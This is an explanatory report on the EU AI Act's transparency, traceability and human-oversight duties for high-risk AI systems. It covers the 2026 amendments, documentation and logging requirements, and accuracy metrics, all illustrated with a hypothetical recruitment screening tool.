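# Transparency, traceability and human oversight for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

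## What counts as high-risk AI, who has duties and when they begin

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It grades AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. It applies lighter disclosure rules to chatbots and synthetic media, and adds no obligations for most other systems.

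Three of the duties for high-risk systems concern whether people can find out what a system did and correct it. Transparency means giving information about the system to authorities, the organisations that use it and the people it affects. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how its makers built it and what it did. Human oversight means that a person watches the system and can disregard, override or stop it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, the underlying problem is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a job or a public benefit.

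These requirements began as voluntary guidelines. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had appointed, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, and transparency. Transparency included traceability, which meant documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed to make record-keeping, information about the system and human oversight compulsory, though generally only where both the sector and the particular use were risky. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a regulation with separate articles on technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, numbered 11 to 14 as they are in the final Act.

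Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records. They also added an exemption for low-risk systems within the listed uses and a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk through Annex I, which lists product safety laws, or through Annex III, which lists uses. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the whole Act with the 2026 changes marked.

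Annex I lists EU laws on medical devices, lifts, toys and other products. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Since July 2026 the Act has had a narrower definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or optimises performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

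Annex III works differently, because the same software can be high-risk in one use and not in another. It has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area are high-risk, such as scoring exams or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Assessing a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet is not high-risk, because the creditworthiness entry covers only natural persons.

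Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. A general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as fit for almost anything without consistently excluding those uses. Adding human oversight does not exempt a system, because the Commission treats oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

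A hypothetical company buys a recruitment screening tool from a software firm. The tool screens 20,000 job applications a year, 2,000 of them from suitable candidates. It recommends rejecting 18,000 and advancing the other 2,000, and recruiters make the final decision. The recommended rejections include 800 suitable candidates, or 40 per cent of those who are suitable, even though only about one recommended rejection in 22 is a mistake. Of the 2,000 people the tool recommends advancing, 800 are unsuitable.

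The tool in this hiring example is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. The Commission's draft gives a very similar example, a matching tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to override it. That tool is high-risk because its scores are the main input to the decision. It is enough that a system appreciably influences the hiring process, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

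### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some systems that fall within an Annex III use can still escape the class. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into fixed folders
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
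- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work or reliability.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In its recruitment examples, a system that only writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen performs a narrow procedural task, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not exempt. Converting CVs into a common format counts as preparatory, while scoring them for suitability does not. Providers cannot gain the exemption by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission looks at the combined system and its effect on the individual decision.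 Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned clients that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The screening tool in the hiring example is not exempt, both because it makes a specific recommendation on each applicant and because it profiles them.

The provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, and no outside body has to approve the exemption in advance. It must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to a national authority on request, and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have abolished the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it because, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), registration remains crucial for market surveillance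 and public accountability. They did shorten the database entry, so a provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its reasons. An outsider can therefore see that a company has exempted its hiring software, and on which ground, but must persuade an authority to ask for the reasons.

The guidelines that should settle borderline cases are late. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published its draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* found no formal timeline for adoption, while Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog, reports that the Commission promised to finish by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even the final version will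 not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though in practice a provider who departs from the guidelines should expect to have to explain why.

### Providers, deployers and the articles that bind them

The Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A company that builds a screening tool for its own recruiters is both. The Act applies to providers who sell in the Union, wherever they are based, and to providers and deployers abroad if the system's output is used in the Union.

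A deployer can turn into a provider without writing a line of code. Under Article 25(1) this happens in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The last case is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose the employer drops the screening tool and sets up a general-purpose chatbot, whose provider has clearly excluded recruitment, to score the 20,000 applications. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer takes on the provider's duties, including documenting a system it did not build. The original provider must normally help, but not if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

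The three requirements fall on the two roles as follows.

| Requirement | Articles | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 11, 13 | The provider draws up technical documentation for authorities and instructions for use for the deployer |
| Transparency | 26, 86 | The deployer informs workers and affected people, and explains certain decisions on request |
| Traceability | 12, 18, 19 | The provider builds in automatic logging and keeps the documentation and the logs it controls |
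| Human oversight | 14, 26 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it; the deployer assigns competent overseers |

Article 50 sets separate duties that are also called "transparency". Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These rules apply whether or not the system is high-risk, and they require disclosure that AI is present, not an explanation of how it reached a decision. They also follow a different timetable from the high-risk rules. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking content, and its guidelines have been final since 20 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their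 answers must meet both Article 50 and the high-risk rules.

### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for Annex I systems by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The recitals give two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities responsible for supervising the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs by more than it was worth. Industry had been pushing for a delay for a year. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to delay the rules by two years. That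 September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause of the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood.

Opponents believed that the changes the Commission presented as simplification would weaken protection. In November 2025, a coalition of 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called on the Commission not to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about the delay and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

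That suggestion exposes a weakness in the case for delay. A provider who must prove that its system is accurate and robust has reason to wait for a standard that defines how. But an employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software is screening them, or to give a competent person the authority to overrule it. The legislators postponed both kinds of duty. In the hiring example, the tool recommends rejecting 800 suitable applicants a year, or about 1,070 over the sixteen months before the duties begin. Estimating how many of them the duties would have saved from rejection would require empirical evidence.

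Parliament approved the text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, but 174 members abstained, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Council approved it by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text sets fixed new dates and does not provide for another delay if the supporting documents are late. Some of these documents are still being prepared. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) in November that the Commission was taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete from December 2027.

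Makers of AI-equipped machines faced both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The legislators accepted that the two might overlap and moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly and the sector's own law takes over. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on documentation, logging, instructions, oversight by design, quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list omits Article 26, so the amendment does not oblige the Commission to carry over the deployer's duty to assign a competent overseer, although the machines themselves must allow human oversight.

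For the products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection. Providers may then set aside the corresponding parts of the AI Act, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. Those parts could include the articles on documentation, logs and oversight.

### Systems already on the market

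The treatment of existing systems will matter more to many people than the new dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the high-risk rules apply is subject only to the Act's outright bans, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The sensible reading is that the cut-off moves with the new timetable, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 because they predate the final amendment.

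The protection applies to a system's type and model. According to recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same design afterwards with no additional obligations. The protection has no end date for private customers. If the software firm in the hiring example sells its first licence in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can still sell them the tool in 2032 without the technical documentation, logs or provision for oversight that the Act would otherwise require.

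Older systems intended for public authorities do have a final deadline. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A significant change before then brings the duties forward, as it does for anyone else. Public bodies get no general extension for newer systems. If a city council buys a screening tool that first came on the market in 2028, the tool must comply from the start.

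How long private systems stay outside the high-risk rules therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An old system may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no list of foreseen changes to compare against. It is unclear whether retraining a hiring tool on a new year of applications would end its exemption, and vendors would benefit if it did not.

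### The provisions that were not postponed

The amendment changed the start dates only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). Article 72 on monitoring after sale, Article 73 on reporting serious incidents and Article 86 on the right to an explanation also depend on the high-risk classification, but they are outside those sections and have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

They probably have no effect yet, because Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk and its classification rules do not apply before December 2027. The legislators seem to have assumed as much, since they gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. Article 111(2) also supports this reading, because it exempts operators of older systems from the whole regulation, not only from Chapter III. Article 86 could be read differently.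 It refers to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", and the amendment did not postpone that annex, so a rejected applicant could claim that the right to an explanation already exists. This argument looks weak, because the word "high-risk" in the same phrase depends on Article 6. If it fails, the exclusion of older systems would leave applicants with no right to an explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027, where a private employer uses a tool that reached the market before the cut-off and has not changed significantly since.

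## What providers must document and tell deployers

The provider of a high-risk system must write two documents. The technical documentation must show national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess some systems before sale) that the system complies with the Act. The instructions for use must explain to the deployer how to use the system properly. In the hiring example, the employer receives the instructions with the tool. The Act gives the employer no right to see the technical documentation, even though its recruiters act on the tool's recommendations.

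### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV sets the minimum contents:

- the system's purpose, version and interface, and the hardware and software it works with
- how the provider developed it, including any pre-trained models or tools from other firms
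- the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test data, the metrics and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign
- the human oversight measures the system needs, including technical means of helping deployers interpret its output
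- changes the provider has planned in advance, and those it makes during the system's life
- the risk management system, the cybersecurity measures and the plan for monitoring the system after sale
- the harmonised standards the provider applied, or the solutions it used in their place

Annex IV requires the software firm to record, among its design choices, what its hiring tool optimises for and the assumptions behind that choice. Suppose the firm trained the tool to predict which applicants past recruiters had invited to interview. The tool would have learned those recruiters' preferences, and they may have overlooked people who would have done the job well. An inspector could see this problem from the documentation without examining any code.

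Annex IV also requires providers to document how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used, and to explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. Neither requirement has a qualifier such as "where appropriate".

When AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, the provider draws up a single set of documents covering both the AI Act and the product's own law. The Commission can amend Annex IV as technology changes.

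Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The same period applies to the records of its quality management system, the decisions of any notified body and the EU declaration of conformity, which is the provider's formal statement that the system complies. Authorities must give reasons when they request the documents, and a provider that answers incompletely can be fined. Each member state must also decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt.

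The start of the ten-year period is less clear for software. The Act defines placing on the market as the first time a system is made available in the Union. If the hiring tool first went on sale in January 2028 and never changed substantially, the firm could arguably discard the documentation in January 2038, even if employers were still using the tool. A substantially modified version would probably start a new period, because it needs a new conformity assessment.

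Smaller firms can provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must create. The original Act offered this option to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff. The 2026 amendment extended it to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. According to recital 6 of the amending regulation, firms that outgrow the SME category face similar administrative burdens. Notified bodies must accept the form, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it.

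The simplified form keeps all the Annex IV elements, so its effect depends on how much detail it requires for each. A small provider's system can still affect many people. A firm with 40 employees could sell a tool that screens millions of applicants, and if the form had room for only one accuracy figure, an authority would have too little information to judge the tool.

### The instructions for use

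The instructions must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Importers and distributors must check that the instructions accompany the system. Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents, which the table below shows with invented entries for the hiring tool. The qualifiers in the first column come from the Act. Osborne Clarke reproduces its amended text.

| Point of Article 13(3) | What the provider must state | Possible entry for the hiring tool |
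|---|---|---|
| (a) | Who the provider is and how to contact it | The software firm's name and address |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | First screening of applications for office jobs |
| (b)(ii) | Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the metrics used, and what could change the results | Error rates, and a warning that they depend on the mix of applicants |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances of normal use or foreseeable misuse that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Recruiters may confirm rejections without reading the applications |
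| (b)(iv), where applicable | The system's technical means of helping to explain its output | Whether the tool can show what lowered a score |
| (b)(v), when appropriate | Performance for particular people or groups | The share of suitable older applicants it rejects |
| (b)(vi), when appropriate | Specifications for input data, and relevant facts about the training and test data | Accepted languages, and the jobs and years the training data cover |
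| (b)(vii), where applicable | Information for interpreting the output | What a score of 34 means and where the cut-off lies |
| (c), if any | Changes planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | Yearly retraining on new applications |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including aids to interpretation | A function for reopening rejected applications |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | How often the firm repeats its tests |
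| (f), where relevant | How to collect, store and interpret the logs | How to export the record of one recommendation |

The two documents can differ in what they include about performance for particular groups. The provider must always report this performance to authorities in the technical documentation, but must tell the deployer only "when appropriate". A firm selling a hiring tool would struggle to argue that telling the employer is not appropriate, since employers must obey discrimination law whatever software they use. But the firm makes that judgement first, and an employer that has never seen the figures cannot easily challenge their omission.

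The quality of the instructions also limits what the deployer can do later. Article 26 requires the employer to use the tool according to the instructions and to base its monitoring on them. The employer must also use the Article 13 information for its data protection impact assessment, where the law requires one. If the instructions don't mention that the tool performs badly on career changers, recruiters can follow the instructions and still have no reason to look at those applications more closely.

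### What an accuracy figure can hide

The Act requires the instructions to state a level of accuracy but does not specify which measure to use. A year's results from the hiring tool show why the choice matters.

| | Tool recommends advancing | Tool recommends rejecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 800 | 17,200 | 18,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

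The tool rejects 800 suitable applicants and advances 800 unsuitable ones. It is right about the other 18,400 of the 20,000, so its accuracy is 92 per cent, even though it rejects 40 per cent of the suitable applicants.

The two figures are compatible because 90 per cent of the applicants are unsuitable and the tool correctly rejects most of them. A program that rejected every applicant would be 90 per cent accurate, only two percentage points less than the hiring tool.

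The 4.4 per cent error rate among recommended rejections makes the tool look just as good. A provider could truthfully report both figures in its instructions, and an employer would still not know how many suitable candidates the tool recommends rejecting.

To reveal this, the sheet needs three figures:

- sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants the tool advances: 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60 per cent
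- specificity, the share of unsuitable applicants it rejects: 17,200 ÷ 18,000 = 95.6 per cent
- the base rate, the share of applicants in the test who were suitable: 2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10 per cent

The employer can calculate everything else from these, including how the tool might perform on its own applicants. Suppose it recruits for a specialised post and half of its 20,000 applicants are suitable. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, accuracy falls to about 78 per cent (half of 60 plus half of 95.6). The tool now recommends rejecting 4,000 suitable people, who make up nearly 30 per cent of its recommended rejections. The provider ought to warn of this under point (b)(ii), which covers foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

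Separate figures for each group can show still more. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 suitable applicants are over 50, and the tool rejects 350 of them and 450 of the 1,500 younger ones. It then rejects 70 per cent of the suitable older applicants and 30 per cent of the suitable younger ones, but the total number of suitable applicants rejected is still 800 and the accuracy is still 92 per cent.

All of these calculations assume that someone knows which applicants were suitable. In a test, the provider has to determine this from labels, such as recruiters' past decisions or the later performance of people who were hired. If the labels are recruiters' decisions, "92 per cent accurate" means that the tool agrees with those recruiters 92 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right. The employer will also struggle to find the tool's mistakes, because it seldom learns how a rejected applicant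 would have performed. The provider should therefore explain in the instructions how it defined suitability. Annex IV includes labelling procedures in the technical documentation, while Article 13 requires information about test data in the instructions only when appropriate.

A provider that published only the 92 per cent figure would be in a weak legal position. Article 15(3) requires it to declare the "relevant" accuracy metrics, and the instructions as a whole must be complete and clear. Sensitivity is clearly relevant to a tool whose most serious error is rejecting someone suitable. But no provision mentions sensitivity, so an authority would have to argue the point case by case until a standard or a court settles it. A separate draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is due, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, a European project that follows information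 technology standards.

### What "sufficiently transparent" requires

Article 13(1) requires the provider to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, so a well-written document is not enough. The Act does not define "sufficiently transparent". If the hiring tool gives an applicant 34 points out of 100 and recommends rejection, it is unclear how much the recruiter needs to know about the score.

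On a narrow reading, the recruiter needs to know what the score measures, where the cut-off lies and how often scores in that range are wrong, but the tool does not have to give reasons for the individual score. Article 13(3) supports this reading, because the provider must describe the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have none. The drafting history also supports it. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that deployers should understand a system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected, but the final Article 13 does not include that wording.

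Others read the article much more broadly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which translates the legal requirements into technical checks, takes Article 13 to cover the system's decision-making logic, the explainability of the model and the traceability of data and processes. Its checks include "local interpretability", meaning explanations of individual results. The paper also includes telling end users that they are dealing with AI, and it lists regulators and auditors among the people who must be able to understand the system. This goes further than the text of Article 13, which covers information for deployers. Information for the authorities falls under Article 11, and notices to users fall under Article 50. Recital 72 gives the broad reading some support, since it says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

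A third reading starts from the deployer's duties. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) treats Article 13 as governing transparency from provider to deployer, with usable explanations as the aim. It suggests that "Explanation Cards", a form of documentation for explanation algorithms, could help providers meet the requirement. The second sentence of Article 13(1) supports this practical reading, because it ties the type and degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. Deployers' duties include monitoring the system and assigning people who can oversee it.

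This practical reading fits the text best. A recruiter deciding whether to disregard a score of 34 needs some indication of what in the application produced it. Without one, the recruiter can only accept the score or assess the application from scratch. A tool that only flags a missing certificate would need far less explanation, because the recruiter can check for the certificate directly.

The practical reading does not settle what a provider should do if no reliable method exists for explaining its model's individual results. The applicant's right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside Section 3, so on this reading Article 13 does not clearly oblige the software firm to equip the employer to explain a rejection to the applicant, even though the employer may have to do so.

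### Information from suppliers

Providers can document only what they know, and few build every part of a system themselves. Article 25 addresses this with separate rules for when another company has taken over the role of provider and when another company has supplied a part.

When a company becomes the provider of a system that someone else built, for example by selling the hiring tool under its own name, the initial provider must help it. The original Act described this help in general terms, and the 2026 amendment added a list. Where relevant, the initial provider must:

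- supply technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- inform the new provider of known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The second item is probably the most useful in practice. A company that takes over a hiring tool could test it for months before finding that it misreads CVs with career breaks, a flaw the original developers may have known about for years.

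As worded, the opt-out for initial providers that rule out high-risk uses can protect only makers of systems that are not already high-risk. The maker of the hiring tool therefore could not use it against a company that rebrands the tool. But an employer that violates a chatbot maker's terms by setting up the chatbot to score applicants would owe the authorities a full Annex IV file, including facts about training data it has never seen, and would probably have to give up the project.

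The opt-out also has to match how the company sells its product. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot maker that forbids recruitment in its terms but advertises CV screening on its website could itself be the provider of a high-risk system. The maker would then have to give the employer instructions for use.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements free of charge.

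Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement. For example, a volunteer who maintains an open-source program for reading PDF files does not need one with a company that builds the program into a hiring tool. The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and many other products, even when they are open-source.

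The supplier of a general-purpose model also has duties under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025. It must give companies that want to build the model into their systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes:

- the tasks the model is intended for and the kinds of system it can go into
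- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier curated them

Companies that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have also committed to answering requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

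This list would not give the software firm the figures it needs for its instructions. Annex XII does not require error rates for any particular use, and a model supplier will rarely know how well its model judges applications for accounting jobs in Portugal, so the software firm has to test this itself. It needs the supplier to provide a stable version of the model to test, disclose known failures and give notice before changing the model. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the sensitivity of 60 per cent stated in the instructions may no longer be accurate. These terms belong in the written agreement, although the Act does not spell them out.

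Article 53(2) exempts suppliers of free, open-source models from the Annex XII duty, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Yet Article 25(4) seems to require a written agreement between the supplier and every company that uses the model in a high-risk system. A developer who posts a model publicly online may not know who those companies are. An open-source licence is arguably a written agreement, but a standard one contains none of the information that Article 25(4) requires.

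The Commission may clear this up. The Brussels think tank CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification (*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). CERRE stressed that AI systems change frequently, so the two subjects will often arise together.

### How complete existing documentation is

No provider has to produce an Annex IV file before December 2027, and authorities will keep most of those files confidential. Researchers have therefore studied model cards, the short public documents in which developers describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Most of the studies examine cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These studies matter for high-risk systems because many companies build on these models, and recital 89 of the Act encourages open-source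 developers to publish model cards.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) summarises a study in which Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards. They found that fewer than half of the models had a card, and that developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact.

Where model cards exist, they describe the technology better than its risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards by category. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60 per cent listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20 per cent had any information on interpretability. A company relying on these cards would seldom find the information about interpreting outputs that Article 13 requires it to give deployers.

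*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025), a smaller qualitative study, compared 26 guidelines on ethics and AI with three documentation frameworks, three earlier quantitative studies and ten model cards. It found that developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability and neglected explainability, user autonomy and fairness. Ten cards are too few to give percentages, but the pattern matches the larger samples.

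Completeness scores can also overstate how much has been documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's components. Nearly all identified the model, but the fields on AI-specific transparency were weak or empty. Many description fields contained text that didn't meaningfully describe anything. An authority that only checked whether each Annex IV heading had an entry would miss such text.

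*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores using AI to write model cards. Current language models can turn test reports and code into readable text, which should reduce the cost of an Annex IV file, but they cannot report the results of a test that nobody ran. If the software firm never measured how its tool treats applicants over 50, a language model can only leave the entry blank or make up a result.

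These studies probably overstate how bad the compulsory documents will be. Model cards are voluntary, many come from hobbyists and students, and they describe models rather than finished systems. A company that risks a fine and has to sign its test reports has more reason to be thorough. *Studying AI Act Mentions* also notes that most of the research was done before the Act began to apply, and that the few studies that refer to the Act check only particular provisions against one type of document. But the gaps are where the Act is most demanding, and a provider that builds on a poorly documented model will have to fill them through its own testing.

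### The draft transparency standard

A harmonised standard could settle many of the open questions, such as which accuracy figures belong in the instructions. A joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing the candidate for Article 13, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to its public abstract on StandICT.eu, it will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

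Little else is public. The European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter on the committee's work, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), explains that all ongoing projects are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the draft requires explanations of individual results or follows the narrow reading of Article 13. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

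The numbering has changed, which can mislead anyone looking for the draft. In February 2026, Part 1 covered transparency, logging and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The committee then split up Part 1. The version of Part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, covers only logging. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3.

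The transparency part is the slowest of the three. DIN, the German standards institute, opened Part 3 for comment from 7 August to 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry. It lists the draft of Part 2, which covers transparency, for January 2027. That listing has the new abstract on transparency but still uses the old title, "Accuracy and robustness".

That leaves little time before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The public enquiry on the committee's quality management standard closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes for approval, and the finished standard appeared by July. If the transparency draft goes out in January 2027, stays open for two months and then moves at the same pace, it could be ready around September 2027. The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official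 Journal before providers could rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

Providers can already use an international standard, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, as a checklist. The AI Standards Hub's page *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* describes it as a taxonomy of information elements, intended to help different groups identify what they need to know about a system. Following this standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A provider that has no harmonised standard to follow must describe in its technical documentation how it met the requirements. For the software firm, this would include justifying its choice of accuracy figures.

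## What the system must record while it runs

The technical documentation shows how the provider built and tested a system. The Act relies on logs, which the system creates automatically while it runs, to show what it did with a particular job application. In the hiring example, a good log would let someone find out months later which version of the tool scored an application, what it recommended and what the recruiter did next, although the Act does not clearly require that much detail.

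### What Article 12 requires

Article 12(1) requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. A recruiter's own notes would not meet this requirement, because the recording has to be automatic. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendment postponed the article without changing its wording.

The article requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes. For most systems it does not list those events, so the provider has to work out what they are for its product. The hiring tool might record the following:

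| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Possible events for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | The firm installs a new model; the share of applicants the tool rejects rises sharply |
| (b) Helping the provider monitor the system after sale | The tool scores an application; a recruiter overturns its recommendation |
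| (c) Helping the deployer monitor the system in use | The tool cannot read part of a CV; a recruiter confirms a rejection without opening the application |

"Risk" in point (a) has a special meaning taken from general product law. A system presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A tool that rejects 70 per cent of suitable older applicants and 30 per cent of suitable younger ones may well present a risk in this sense, though a single mistaken rejection probably does not.

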